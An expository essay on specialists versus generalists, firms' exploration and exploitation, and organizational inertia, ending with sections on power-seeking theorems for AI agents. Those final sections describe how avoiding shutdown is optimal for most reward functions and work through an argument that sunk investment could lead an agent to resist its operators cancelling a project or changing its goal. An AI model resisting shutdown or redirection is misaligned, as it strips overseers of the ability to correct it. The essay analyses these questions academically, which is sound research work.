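An example with invented numbers shows how this could work. Suppose a field has ten known results and its specialists have already tried every pair, so they have none left to try. A generalist who knows five results in this field and five in another has 25 untried pairs across the two. Now six new results arrive. A specialist learns all of them and has 75 untried pairs, because each new result can go with any old one or with another new one. The generalist has time to learn only three, which gives him 18 untried pairs within the field and 40 across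 the two fields. His total of 58 is now smaller than the specialist's 75.

The specialist's pairs may also be better, because results from the same field are easier to combine and ideas that cross fields more often produce nothing useful.

Familiar methods can also keep specialists in a slow field from seeing better ones. In 1942 Abraham Luchins gave people a series of puzzles about measuring water with jugs, all of which they could solve by the same laborious method. He then gave them puzzles that also had a much simpler solution. None of the people who had practiced the full series found it, compared with over 60% of those he had warned to be careful. A steady supply of new results may reduce this problem by giving specialists something new to work with.

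But in the invented example, the new results also helped the generalist, whose untried pairs rose from 25 to 58, so more opportunities alone can't explain why real generalists in fast fields did worse. Teodoridis and colleagues think the reason is competition. Mathematicians get most of the credit for a theorem by proving it first, and they have limited time to read other people's work. If specialists reach the new results sooner, less credit is left for everyone else.

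Changes in collaboration fit this explanation. In slower fields, specialists' number of collaborators fell by about 10% relative to generalists'. In fast fields, it rose by about 37%, a figure that again combines the published estimates. Generalists in fast fields had 23% fewer collaborators than would be expected from generalists elsewhere, and they cut back mainly on working with other generalists.

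Still, these figures don't show whether collaborators made specialists more successful or success attracted collaborators. They are also based on small numbers, since the average mathematician in the sample had only about one collaborator every two years.

If competition explains much of the effect, specializing is partly a way to avoid losing to people with deeper knowledge. A generalist might do well in a field with few specialists, even when the field is changing quickly. Someone choosing a subject therefore needs to consider both how fast it is changing and how many others are likely to specialize in it.

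### Skills that go out of date

Studies of education and work seem to support the opposite conclusion. In *General Education, Vocational Education, and Labor-Market Outcomes over the Lifecycle* (2017), Eric Hanushek and colleagues used survey data from 11 countries to compare people trained for a particular occupation with people who had a more general education. Vocational training made people more likely to have a job when they were young, but the advantage shrank with age, and later in life people with a general education were more likely to be working. The pattern was strongest in countries that rely heavily on apprenticeships.

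The researchers interpret this as the downside of being less adaptable. Someone who learned a trade at 18 is ready to work at once, but by 50 may know how to do a job that employers no longer need.

The main comparison, though, is between people of different ages at one time, rather than following the same people through their careers. If the kind of person who chose vocational training changed over the decades, that could explain part of the pattern. The training may still be a reasonable choice for a worker who values early income highly, or needs it to support a family, even if it means worse prospects at 55.

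In *Earnings Dynamics, Changing Job Skills, and STEM Careers* (2020), David Deming and Kadeem Noray measured more directly how fast jobs change, using online job advertisements from 2007 to 2019 to track changes in the skills employers asked for in each occupation. Graduates in subjects such as computer science and engineering start with much higher pay than other graduates, but this advantage declines rapidly as they gain experience. In an early version of the research, it fell by more than half in the first ten years. These graduates also tend to leave the fastest-changing occupations as they get older.

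Deming and Noray describe a career as a race between learning and obsolescence. The arithmetic applied earlier to Lockheed's experience shows how a worker can keep learning yet end up with no more useful skills than she started with. Suppose a new graduate has 50 useful skills and learns 10 more each year. In a slow-changing job, where 5% of skills go out of date annually, she has about 110 after ten years. In a fast-changing job, where 20% do, she still has 50. She has worked just as hard, but her employer could hire a new graduate with as many useful skills.

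This is a reason to choose a slower-changing career only if the starting pay is similar. If a faster-changing career pays more at first, a graduate can benefit from the higher pay for several years, even as the advantage shrinks, and then move. Leaving has a switching cost, but many technical graduates do move, which suggests that their early specialization doesn't trap them completely.

### Change that adds and change that replaces

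The findings on mathematicians and on technical jobs are compatible if the kind of change was different.

The Soviet results added to mathematics without making any earlier theorem false, and mathematicians often needed the older theorems to understand the new ones. When a company abandons a programming language, by contrast, it replaces one set of tasks with another. Detailed knowledge of the old language then helps little, except where the new one works the same way.

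A calculation shows how the two kinds of change affect the choice between specialists and generalists. Let *s* be the share of someone's knowledge of a field that is still useful after a change, and let *m* be the number by which the change multiplies the value of that remaining knowledge. A specialist has 10 units of knowledge in the field, while a generalist has 5 there and 5 in another field that stays the same.

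| Type of change | *s* | *m* | Specialist | Generalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New results make old knowledge more useful | 1 | 1.4 | 14 | 12 |
| Half the old knowledge becomes useless | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | 7.5 |
| Half becomes useless, the rest triples in value | 0.5 | 3 | 15 | 12.5 |

The specialist comes out ahead when *s* × *m* is greater than 1. If 70% of the old knowledge survives, as Benkard estimated for the two versions of the L-1011, the surviving knowledge must become at least 43% more valuable. The formula doesn't include the pace of change, although faster change of either kind takes effect sooner.

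Teodoridis and colleagues recognize this limit on their result. They point out that Einstein's physics challenged assumptions that Newtonian physicists had relied on. After such a revolution, specialists may have no advantage over generalists and may be slower to accept it.

However, none of these studies tested the distinction directly, and they differ in other ways that could explain their results. Teodoridis and colleagues measured mathematicians' success by citations and compared narrow with broad researchers, while Deming and Noray measured pay and compared graduates at different stages of their careers. Career stage doesn't show whether someone specialized, since an experienced programmer can be a specialist or a generalist. A better test would compare specialists and generalists in the same occupation, both when new tasks build on the old ones and when they replace them.

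Someone who has to choose before such a test exists can ask whether newcomers will still have to learn the old material. A student who took up Fourier analysis in 1992 needed most of what people had known in 1988, so the older specialists had a head start. Specialists lose that head start if students can go straight to the new material.

The same change can affect the value of specialists' experience differently, even within one industry. When photography went digital, knowledge of how to make film lost most of its value, but knowledge of how to design lenses did not. So specialists can often commit heavily to something that will outlast the product. NUMMI's procedures for redesigning jobs were specialized too, but the plant could reuse them for each new car.

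## Do firms gain by balancing exploration and exploitation?

When photography went digital, a film company could in principle have had one division keep improving film while another learned to make digital cameras. Michael Tushman and Charles O'Reilly recommended this arrangement in 1996, and called an organization "ambidextrous" if it can explore and exploit at the same time. If ambidextrous firms do better than others, a firm doesn't have to choose between using what it knows and adapting. Other researchers think organizations survive mainly by changing very little.

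### Separate units under one leadership

Tushman and O'Reilly wanted separate units because exploration and exploitation call for different habits. A plant manager who earns a bonus for cutting defects has little reason to try an untested process, and a research team that had to justify every experiment by this year's savings would run hardly any. Each unit therefore has its own staff, procedures and culture. A single senior team runs both, so it can share money and know-how between them and keep the profitable old business from taking resources the new one needs. NUMMI did something similar on a small scale by having some groups prepare a new model while others kept producing.

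*Structural and Contextual Approaches to Ambidexterity* (Fourne, Rosenbusch and colleagues, 2019) combined 114 studies covering 33,492 organizations and found that having separate units for exploration and exploitation helps firms of all sizes balance the two. But a firm can balance them without earning more. Chehab and Liu add that it's unclear whether firms do better by balancing across their units or within each one.

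Balancing exploration and exploitation, known as ambidexterity, is closer to hedging than to flexibility. A company that splits its budget between an old business and a new one has some protection if either fails, but it may find the split hard to change.

### A very small average effect

*Organizational Ambidexterity and Performance* (Junni, Sarala and colleagues, 2013) pooled the results of earlier studies. Its corrected estimate of the correlation between ambidexterity and performance was only 0.06, according to *Learning organizational ambidexterity* (2019). If both measures follow a bell curve, the more ambidextrous of two randomly chosen firms would perform better about 52% of the time.

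Junni and colleagues found stronger effects in studies that measured performance by people's perceptions instead of financial results. A manager who is proud of his company may report that it explores well, exploits well and makes good profits, even if the three are only weakly related. Effects were also stronger with "combined" measures, which typically add or multiply a firm's exploration and exploitation scores. A firm that does a lot of both scores higher on these measures than one that does equally little of both, so part of the benefit may come from doing more of both rather than from balancing them.

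A small average can also hide large effects that cancel out, if balance helps some firms and hurts others.

### Word counts from the news

Uotila, Maula and colleagues (2009), in *Exploration, Exploitation, and Financial Performance*, followed 279 companies from the 1989 S&P 500 index until 2004. Most were manufacturers, but the sample also included information technology firms. The researchers based their measure of exploration on the words March had used to define it. A program searched 258,513 Reuters stories for exploration words, such as those beginning with "search", "risk" or "innovat", and exploitation words, such as those beginning with "refine", "production" or "efficien". The researchers removed obvious false matches such as "PlayStation" and "Internet Explorer". A company's exploration share for the year was the fraction of the matched words that were exploration words.

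The measure of performance was Tobin's Q, the market value of a company's assets divided by their book value. Share prices reflect the profits investors expect, so Q can rise before exploration increases profits.

The table shows what the published estimates imply for a company in an industry with average research spending, compared with a company whose news contained only exploitation words.

| Exploration share | 0% | 25% | 50% | 73% | 100% |
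|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on Tobin's Q in one year | 0 | +0.07 | +0.11 | +0.12 | +0.10 |

Uotila and colleagues describe the relationship between exploration and performance as an inverted U and report that about 80% of the companies explored less than the optimal amount. But the curve hardly falls after its peak, and the term that makes it fall was only weakly significant (p < 0.1). The evidence that some exploration is better than none is therefore much stronger than the evidence that a company can explore too much.

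In industries that spend more on research, the effect of exploration was larger, but the best share stayed at about 73%. In industries that spend little, the share made almost no difference. On these estimates, a company in a technologically dynamic industry has more to gain from finding the right balance.

A 73% share of exploration words doesn't mean that a company should spend 73% of its budget on exploration. The researchers had people classify a separate set of articles. Those about exploration contained 4.5 exploration words and 1.6 exploitation words per 1,000, a share of 74%. Those about exploitation contained 1.5 and 3.0, a share of 33%. A company that only explored would therefore score about 74%, almost exactly the supposed best balance. This comparison is rough because the articles covered only 14 companies, but it makes it hard to know what the 80% of companies below the peak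 should have done differently.

### Insurers that kept their balance

Luger, Raisch and Schimmer (2018), in *Dynamic Balancing of Exploration and Exploitation*, studied what happens to a firm that stays balanced. They started with the 81 companies in a 1999 index of insurers and kept 57 after removing brokers and firms with too little data. They then counted March's words in 34,853 of the insurers' press releases from 1999 to 2014, and subtracted each firm's usual count so that a firm that calls everything "innovative" wouldn't look exploratory. They scored each firm's balance as

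exploration share × exploitation share.

An even split scores 0.25, an 80/20 split scores 0.16, and a firm that does only one of the two scores 0.

To check the word counts, they also classified the actions described in a tenth of the firms' press releases. Munich Re's purchase of an American health insurer counted as exploitation because it strengthened an existing business, while Sun Life's purchase of a stake in a web software company counted as exploration. The two methods agreed 83% of the time.

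Luger and colleagues expected firms that balance exploration and exploitation to get stuck in that balance. They reasoned that senior managers who have spent years building it will defend it against pressure to favor one side. The separate units and control systems are also hard to dismantle. As long as exploration and exploitation support each other, profits may stay high enough to hide that the balance no longer suits the market. Spare cash should make this worse, because a rich firm can ignore poor results for longer.

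The data fit this account. The more balanced an insurer was in one quarter, the less its exploration share changed in the next, especially if it had plenty of cash or had passed much of its risk to other insurers.

However, the scale of the measure could produce the same pattern. Suppose a firm's exploration share were a random number between 0% and 100% each quarter. It would move by an average of 25 percentage points from a starting share of 50%, but by 50 points from 0% or 100%. Balanced firms would appear more stable even though nothing held them in place. The relationship between balance and later change would even be stronger than the one in the insurers' quarterly data. The researchers controlled for each firm's usual level of balance, but this doesn't remove the problem. The average insurer's share also moved by 28 percentage points from one quarter to the next, which doesn't suggest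 a fixed strategy.

### When balance helped and when it hurt

The performance results don't depend on that finding. Luger and colleagues treated 1999 to 2005 as a period of discontinuous change. Before September 11, 2001, insurers didn't regard terrorism as a major risk, and their policies didn't exclude it. Afterward they had to develop terrorism insurance and new ways of modeling catastrophes. Hurricane Katrina also caused unprecedented losses in 2005. Luger and colleagues treated 2006 to 2014 as a period of incremental change, because later disasters such as Hurricane Sandy didn't force insurers to rethink their methods.

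In the first period, the estimated return on equity was about 0.4 percentage points lower for an evenly balanced insurer than for a completely one-sided one. In the second period, it was about 0.4 points higher. These differences are noticeable relative to the average return of 3.1% in the quarterly data, but most insurers were neither perfectly balanced nor completely one-sided. The difference between an even split and an 80/20 split was only about 0.14 points in each period.

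Across all the years, the two effects roughly cancel out, and a similar cancellation might explain why Junni and colleagues found such a small average. Luger and colleagues explain both effects by arguing that balancing takes practice. A firm gets better at it while conditions are fairly stable, but after a large shock it needs to favour either exploration or exploitation, and its skill at balancing holds it back.

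The second period also includes the 2008 financial crisis, when the US government rescued the insurer AIG, so "incremental" is a doubtful description. But the researchers got a similar result without splitting the years, finding that balance went with lower returns when sales growth in a firm's markets was more volatile.

A bigger problem is that the study measured "maintaining" a balance over only three quarters. It compared firms' average balance scores over three quarters with their average returns over three quarters. Nine months is a short time for a company to benefit from practice or suffer from rigidity. A low balance score could also belong either to a firm that had just shifted toward exploration or exploitation in response to a shock, or to one that had only exploited for twenty years. The results suggest that balance was a poor policy for insurers in turbulent years, but they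 don't suggest that adapting was better than not changing.

### Why selection may favor inertia

Michael Hannan and John Freeman argued in 1984 that changing little helps organizations survive, because customers, lenders and regulators prefer organizations that perform reliably and can account for their decisions. Kelly and Amburgey (1991) illustrate accountability with medicine, where society wants licensed doctors to follow accepted procedures and may care less whether each patient recovers completely.

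To perform reliably, an organization standardizes its routines, and people come to take them for granted, which makes the organization hard to change. Unreliable organizations fail more often, so the survivors tend to be inert. Hannan and Freeman applied this argument mainly to an organization's core, such as its mission, technology and lines of authority. A bank that becomes an insurer has to learn new work and win the trust of new customers, much as a new company would, while replacing its logo would carry little risk.

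Selection can make an industry more inert even if no organization in it changes. Suppose half the firms are rigid and close at 2% a year, while the other half are adaptable and close at 6%. After 20 years, about 70% of the remaining firms are rigid. The main theorem in *The evolution of inertia* (Hannan, Pòlos and Carroll, 2004) is that the median level of inertia rises over time in a population with no newcomers. Selection for inertia is stronger among more intricate organizations, presumably because changing one part forces changes in others.

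This theory is about survival more than profit. The reference entry *Organizational Ecology* says it links inertia to superior performance, but an organization can survive for decades with mediocre results if its lenders and customers trust it.

### Finnish newspapers

Terry Amburgey, Dawn Kelly and William Barnett tested the theory in 1993 with records of 1,011 Finnish newspapers over 193 years. When a newspaper made an organizational change, its risk of failure rose immediately and then declined over time. A change also made another change of the same type more likely, and this effect faded too. The consequences of a change depended partly on the newspaper's age at the time.

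Because the added risk declines over time, a change can be worth making if the newspaper has time to recover. Suppose a newspaper normally has a 5% chance of closing each year. A change adds 5 percentage points to that risk in the first year, and the added risk halves every year after that, so it totals about 10 points. If the new arrangement lowers the normal risk from 5% to 4%, the newspaper needs about ten years to make up for the disruption. A newspaper that makes such a change every two years carries an average added risk of about 5 points a year, which is far more than it gains.

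Very frequent change in the market can therefore be a reason not to reorganize, because the market changes again before the organization has recovered from the last reorganization. The danger is greater because organizations tend to repeat changes. People who have just reorganized know how to do it, and they may see the next problem as a reason to do it again.

But the newspapers may have changed because they were already in trouble. If a newspaper that is losing readers redesigns itself and closes a year later, the redesign will look harmful even if it did no damage. This could also explain why the risk fades, since the weakest newspapers close soon after changing and the stronger ones remain. Other tests of Hannan and Freeman's theory have had mixed results, and several found no increase in failures after a change.

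### Failed firms and chosen strategies

The studies of larger companies face the opposite problem, because firms that fail can drop out of the data. Suppose half the firms that explore earn 10 and half lose 6, for an average of 2, while every firm that exploits earns 3. If the losing firms close before anyone collects the data, the explorers appear to earn 10. This could matter a good deal in a crisis. *Exploration and exploitation in crisis environment* (Osiyevskyy, Shirokova and Ritala, 2020) reports that exploration during a crisis improves performance but also makes it less reliable.

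Both word-count studies chose companies from an index as it stood in the first year, which reduced the problem but couldn't remove it entirely. Uotila and colleagues' 279 companies would have provided 4,185 annual observations if all had stayed in the data from 1990 to 2004, but the estimates use 2,754. Some companies may have had missing figures, while others had probably merged or failed. The number of insurers fell from 53 in the first period to 47 in the second.

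Press releases and news stories also show only what companies make public. A firm may keep its most exploratory projects secret so that competitors don't copy them, and would then look more committed to exploitation than it is.

Companies also don't choose their strategies at random. A profitable firm can afford to experiment, and a firm that expects trouble may start to experiment before its profits fall. Uotila and colleagues used each company's earlier figures to allow for this. Luger and colleagues repeated their analysis using only the part of each insurer's balance between exploration and exploitation that its past returns didn't predict, and the results held. Neither method can allow for something the managers knew and the researchers didn't, such as a large contract about to end.

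### What remains untested in the simulations

The evidence from companies best fits the least disputed prediction, that some exploration is better than none when conditions are fairly stable. Posen and Levinthal's more surprising prediction, that organizations should explore less as change becomes more frequent, remains untested. Research spending in an industry doesn't show how often the best strategy changes. The insurers' two periods differ mainly in how severe the shocks were, and the first had only two that the researchers single out, or about one every 14 quarters. A simulated organization tries one option per period, but nobody knows how many strategies an insurer can try in a quarter, so the insurers' shocks can't be classed as frequent or rare by the standards of the simulation.

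Luger and colleagues take the simulations to mean that firms should favor either exploration or exploitation when change is discontinuous. Their results don't show which of the two the more successful insurers favored. Stieglitz and colleagues' simulation would suggest exploration, since exploring worked better after large, rare shocks and inertia worked better when conditions often reversed.

The predictions about how organizations should learn are even further from being tested. To find out whether slow learners can do without deliberate exploration, researchers would need to know what managers believed about each option and how much one bad result changed their minds. Wilden, Hohberger and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting James March (1991)*, examined 3,949 articles that cite March and found that few researchers had extended his simulation. Of the words March used to describe exploration,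 "innovation" was by far the most common in the articles' abstracts, while "variation" and "experimentation" were rare. But innovation is not the same as exploration in the simulations, where an organization explores when it picks an option it currently believes is worse than another. A company that launches an innovative product because it expects it to be its best seller is exploiting what it believes.

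The bandit simulations leave out the disadvantages of switching itself. The newspaper study suggests that these can include a higher risk of failure, at least when switching requires reorganizing.

A retail chain could assign strategies to its shops at random, which researchers can't do with insurance companies. It could tell some shops to try a new price or display every week and others to keep whatever has worked best, then compare the two groups' profits, both in towns where customers' tastes change quickly and in towns where they don't.

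## Do capable agents keep their options open?

Companies mostly pursue profit, so researchers can use it to compare their strategies, but nobody knows what goals future artificial agents will have. A theorem that Turner and colleagues published in 2019 and later revised nevertheless predicts that, in certain environments, most goals will lead such agents to keep their options open. Even if specialists often beat generalists, that wouldn't necessarily contradict the prediction, because many of the commitments that are profitable for firms don't close off the kind of option the theorem counts.

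### What the theorems prove

The agent in the theorem moves between a finite number of states, such as the squares of a maze. A reward function gives each state a number, and a discount rate γ between 0 and 1 determines how much later rewards count. The agent knows the whole environment and its own reward function, and it always acts to maximize its total discounted reward.

Turner and colleagues ask which action is optimal for most reward functions. Suppose one action leads straight to outcome X, while another leads to a later choice between Y and Z. Rewards of 10, 5 and 0 can be assigned to the three outcomes in six ways, each a different reward function. Committing to X is optimal in the two where X gets the 10, and moving toward the later choice is optimal in the other four.

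The proof relies on symmetry. It requires that the possibilities one action leaves open contain a copy of those the other leaves open, as the pair Y and Z contains a copy of X. Swapping the rewards of X and Y turns any reward function that favors X into one that favors the later choice. So whichever three numbers are used as rewards, the reward functions that favor X can't be in the majority.

One version of the result holds for any discount rate, but few environments meet its conditions, because the copy has to match the original step by step. A second version covers many more environments, but only for an agent that maximizes its average reward in the very long run. That average depends only on where the agent ends up, so the agent ignores anything temporary.

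Shutdown is usually a single end state, whereas an agent that stays on can still reach many others. Most reward functions therefore make avoiding shutdown optimal for an agent that optimizes for the long run. Turner and colleagues illustrate this with Pac-Man, in which ghosts kill the player. They keep the game's rules but replace its score with arbitrary reward functions. Most of these still make it best to avoid a nearby ghost, because a living player can reach thousands of endings.

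They also define a measure called POWER, which is how well an agent can do from a given state, averaged over many possible reward functions. If the reward for each outcome is equally likely to be any number from 0 to 1, an agent that can reach only X has a POWER of 1/2. An agent that can choose between Y and Z has a POWER of 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With *n* outcomes to choose from, POWER is *n*/(*n* + 1), so the second outcome adds about 0.17 and the tenth adds about 0.009.

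POWER hardly changes when an agent makes a choice it can easily reverse. If the agent can move between two states in one step in either direction, and rewards lie between 0 and 1, the POWER of the two states differs by at most 1 − γ, which is 0.01 for a patient agent with γ = 0.99. Such an agent loses almost no POWER by walking into a room if it can walk out again, so the prediction matters mainly for commitments that are hard to reverse.

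Going where POWER is greatest isn't always optimal for most goals. In a counterexample from the same paper, one road leads to a place where the agent can reach three end states, and a second road leads to a place where it can reach only two of those three. The first place has more POWER (3/4 against 2/3), but the first road is a detour to either of the two shared end states, so the second road is optimal with probability 2/3.

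*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption that the agent acts optimally. It requires only that the agent's decisions be retargetable, meaning that changing a setting, such as the reward function, can redirect the agent from one outcome to another. In the paper's simplified version of Pac-Man, the game ends when a ghost kills the player or when the player reaches a cherry or an apple. For every utility function that leads an optimizing player to the ghost, two rearrangements of it lead the player to a fruit. At least twice as many utility functions therefore favor survival as favor death, whereas the earlier theorem guaranteed only at least as many. The result doesn't apply to a program that heads for the ghost whatever its settings, because that program isn't retargetable.

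An agent also has to be skilled enough to reach the other outcomes. In the adventure game Montezuma's Revenge, the learning algorithm DQN never gets out of the first room, so rewarding it for something in another room makes no difference. Turner and Tadepalli think a better explorer, such as the algorithm Go-Explore, would be much easier to redirect. They speculate that as learning algorithms improve, trained agents will tend more strongly to keep their options open.

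### The observer is uncertain, not the agent

These results don't imply that the agent hedges. An agent that wants Y knows from the start that it will pick Y. It keeps Z available only because the same path leads to both, and it would lose nothing if someone removed Z. Only the observer is uncertain about which option the agent wants.

A manufacturer who buys a flexible plant is in a different position, because he himself doesn't know what he will want to produce. Suppose an agent doesn't know what X, Y and Z are worth to it, but will find out about Y and Z before choosing between them. Committing to X gives it 1/2 on average and waiting gives it 2/3, so every such agent should wait, not just two-thirds of them.

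Unlike the economic argument, the theorem doesn't depend on new information arriving before the choice. An agent with a settled goal in a well-understood environment has nothing to learn by waiting, yet for most goals it may still choose the option that keeps more outcomes reachable. An observer could easily mistake this for caution.

### When early commitment has an advantage

Suppose again that the agent knows its goal, and that the values of X, Y and Z are independent and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. Committing to X is then best for a third of goals. But practice or large-scale production might make an early start on X more rewarding, so suppose that committing now multiplies the value of X by *m*, where *m* is at least 1.

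If X would otherwise be worth *x*, commitment wins when Y and Z are both below *mx*. The chance of that is (*mx*)² while *mx* is below 1, and 100% after that. Averaging over all values of *x* gives

share of goals for which commitment is best = 1 − 2/(3*m*).

If committing early raises the value of X by one-third (*m* = 4/3), the share rises to half. If it doubles the value of X, the share is two-thirds, the reverse of the original result.

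The table extends the calculation to more alternatives.

| Outcomes in the later choice | No advantage | *m* = 4/3 | *m* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 50% | 67% |
| 5 | 17% | 38% | 58% |
| 10 | 9% | 32% | 55% |
| 100 | 1% | 26% | 50% |

Doubling the value of X makes commitment best for half of all goals, even against 100 alternatives. This is partly because no alternative can be worth more than 1, so the best of 100 is hardly better than the best of ten. If values follow an exponential distribution, in which a few outcomes are worth several times the average, commitment against 100 alternatives is best for only about 9% of goals. An agent whose favorite outcome is far better than all the others should usually hold out for it, even if it could get good at something else.

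Impatience has the same effect as a multiplier. Suppose the later choice takes five more periods to reach than X does, and only the final outcome matters. For an agent with γ = 0.99, the delay is equivalent to *m* = 1.05, and committing to X is best for 37% of goals. For an agent with γ = 0.9, the delay is equivalent to *m* = 1.69, and committing to X is best for 61% of goals.

Commitment also carries the risk of losing X. If X alone can be lost, with probability *p*, then (1 − *p*)*m* replaces *m* in the formula. With *m* = 2 and a one-in-three chance of losing X, commitment is best for half of all goals. If the chance is one in two, the advantage disappears and the share returns to a third. When (1 − *p*)*m* is below 1, the share is its square divided by 3. If a single shock would destroy all three outcomes, *p* affects both choices equally and the share does not change.

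These results are consistent with the theorem because the multiplier breaks the symmetry it requires. Suppose X, Y and Z are worth 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2. Without a multiplier, swapping the values of X and Y turns a goal that favors commitment into one that favors the later choice. With *m* = 2, commitment wins both before the swap (1.8 against 0.5) and after it (1.0 against 0.9), so the proof doesn't apply.

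Treating a double quantity of X as a separate outcome, with a value unrelated to that of a single quantity, could restore the symmetry, but many of the rearranged goals would then prefer less X to more. Turner and Tadepalli require each rearranged goal to belong to the class of goals under consideration, and an observer who considers only agents that want more of what they value would have to exclude the goals that prefer less. The theorem doesn't settle the matter for such agents, so someone has to estimate *m*.

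### Committing to a means

So far, committing to X has meant giving up Y and Z. Many of the commitments firms make aren't like that. A company that builds a plant for one chemical can't easily make another, but it can spend the profits on anything.

Suppose an agent has 10 units of money. X costs 10, while Y and Z cost 18 each. The agent can also spend all its money on a specialized machine that it can never resell but that will earn it 20. Buying the machine is irreversible, but it will let the agent buy whichever of the three it wants. Keeping the money looks more flexible but lets it buy only X. The prediction that capable agents keep their options open would therefore lead us to expect the agent to specialize.

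The machine may become worthless before it earns anything. If this happens with probability *p*, and the three outcomes have the same random values as before, investing is best for 2(1 − *p*)/3 of goals, which is 60% at a 10% risk and 50% at a 25% risk. Agents that want X keep their money, and most of the others invest.

The options open now are easy to confuse with the outcomes open later, as an example from Turner and Tadepalli shows. Suppose the player in Montezuma's Revenge has five possible first moves and will die unless it goes down a ladder. A program that chooses only by the reward of each move will usually pick one of the other four, because there are more of them. A program that chooses by where it ends up will usually take the ladder, because the rest of the game lies beyond it and that one move therefore keeps far more outcomes open than the other four.

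Practice can also widen an agent's choices. Turner and colleagues give an example with two routes and an astronomical number of possible actions. The first route has three endings, but nearly every action leads to the same one, and reaching either of the others requires finding a single right action. The second route has only two endings, both easy to find. A perfect planner has more POWER on the first route, but an agent that is still learning can do more on the second. An agent that practices one narrow task until it can do it reliably may therefore gain a usable option, even though it spends time it could have spent trying other tasks.

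Only commitments that reduce the outcomes an agent can reach conflict with the prediction that capable agents keep their options open. An agent makes such a commitment if it gives away its resources or arranges to switch itself off after finishing one job. Binding oneself against a rival can both remove and add outcomes. Schelling's house buyer, for example, gives up the option of paying more but gains the option of paying less.

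This makes the prediction harder to test by watching what an agent does. An agent that spends everything it has on a solar panel factory may want solar panels, or it may want electricity for some other purpose. The observer would have to wait and see what it does with the panels.

### Useful to have, but not always worth pursuing

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that agents with very different final goals would have similar intermediate ones, such as staying alive and gathering resources, because these help achieve almost any final goal. Philosophers call this instrumental convergence, and several have since objected that showing an action would be useful to an agent isn't enough to show that the agent will take it.

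Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that being a billionaire would probably help him pursue his ends, but he isn't going to try to become one. The money is worth less to him than the time it would take to earn, and he might fail. Having more options can also be a burden, because choosing among them takes effort and other people may resent someone who has more than they do. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) similarly objects that an agent usually has several goals and won't necessarily sacrifice all the others for one. Showing that power would serve many of an agent's goals therefore doesn't show that the agent will accept any consequence to get power.

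Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, to see how much one can predict without knowing an agent's goals. He samples her desires at random from all possible desires, without favoring any outcome. If Sia then makes a single choice between two acts, she is equally likely to prefer either, whatever the acts are.

With three or more acts, small biases appear. Under one natural assumption about how Sia's desires are distributed, she is more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance. Suppose two acts each have a guaranteed result, while a third leads to one of two other results depending on a coin toss. Sia would choose each of the guaranteed acts about 35% of the time and the coin toss about 30% of the time. An average of two values is less likely to be extreme than a single value, so the coin toss is less often the best or the worst of the three.

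Gallow also finds a bias toward acts that give Sia more choices later, which partly supports Turner and colleagues. But he doesn't think this amounts to a bias toward survival, resources or power in any ordinary sense. The two biases he finds may conflict when an agent considers an early commitment, since committing often makes the future more certain but leaves fewer choices.

Gallow disagrees with Turner and colleagues partly about what counts as an outcome. In their examples, an agent can reach the same end state by different routes. Gallow thinks a real agent may also care which route it took. If Sia wants to calculate the digits of π, she may dislike interrupting her calculations to collect more computers, even if she would have more digits in the end. For an agent that cares about the route, bread from the supermarket is a different outcome from bread from the bakery, so the supermarket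 no longer offers everything the bakery does.

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, defends a version of the prediction but finds that it often doesn't apply. He also considers agents with random goals, and counts one position as more powerful than another if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes. If the wider range includes everything in the narrower one and more, an agent with random goals is more likely to choose the more powerful position. If the range is wider in every direction, an agent with any preferences at all will choose that position, even if reaching it carries a small risk.

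The difficulty is that real choices seldom look like this. Nearly every action rules out something that another action would have left open, so neither range includes the other. Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of positions by power can predict what random agents will prefer. His proof uses an example that also bears on hedging and commitment. With four outcomes, it works like this:

- In the first position, the agent can rule out one outcome, and each of the other three then has a probability of 1/3.
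- In the second, it can raise the probability of one outcome to 1/2, which leaves 1/6 for each of the others.

The table shows how well two kinds of agent can do in each position, counting a good outcome as 1 and a bad one as 0.

| | Rule out one outcome | Favor one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Three outcomes are good | 1 | 5/6 |
| Only one outcome is good | 1/3 | 1/2 |

An agent that is easy to please should hedge against the one bad result, while an agent that is hard to please should concentrate on the one good result. Neither position gives more power to both agents, so an observer can't predict an agent's choice without knowing how demanding the agent is.

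Tarsney thinks the prediction is much stronger for an agent that has a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power. An agent with that much power could bring about almost any outcome, so it would have little to regret giving up. He thinks the prediction might be relatively uninformative about agents in a world with many powerful competitors, where seeking power is risky and rules out attractive alternatives such as a quiet private life. Most of the factories, markets and careers in which commitment succeeds are closer to this second situation.

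Other philosophers question how much follows from convergence. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom's argument needs an account of what it means to promote a goal, and doubts that the existing accounts support its more alarming conclusions. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne compare artificial agents to countries. A country may want power without wanting to destroy all its competitors, perhaps because it cares at least a little about the people who live in them. Similarly, an agent could prefer to have more options and still give some up for something else.

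### Would investment make an agent harder to redirect?

An agent that has put resources it can't recover into one project may have more reason to resist when its operators want to change its goal. This argument is theoretical, not an experimental finding. Suppose a project will be worth 100 by the standards of the agent's present goal and will use 80 units of resources that the agent also values. If its operators cancel the project at the start, the agent loses 20. Once it has put 60 units into equipment with no other use, it needs only 20 more to finish, so it would lose 80 if the project were canceled. If resisting would use 50 units, the agent would accept cancellation at the start but resist it later.

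The agent considers only what it still has to spend and what it will get in return, so it isn't committing the sunk cost fallacy. Its earlier investment matters because it has left little more to spend on finishing.

But the operators may value the finished project too, and so be less inclined to cancel it. Equipment that is good for only one job probably wouldn't help an agent much in resisting anyone. An agent that has spent 60 units on such equipment therefore has more reason to resist than one that kept them in cash, but less ability to do so. Operators could keep that reason small by releasing resources in stages, or by choosing equipment that the next project can use.

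The argument also assumes that the agent judges a change of goal by the goal it has now. Gallow's analysis supports this to some extent, since he finds that a random agent is biased toward preserving its desires. He also describes an exception in which an agent, Sia, wants to press the left of two buttons as often as possible. Pressing the left button would make her want to press only the right one, and pressing the right button would make her want to press only the left one. She can best satisfy her current desire by letting her desires change.

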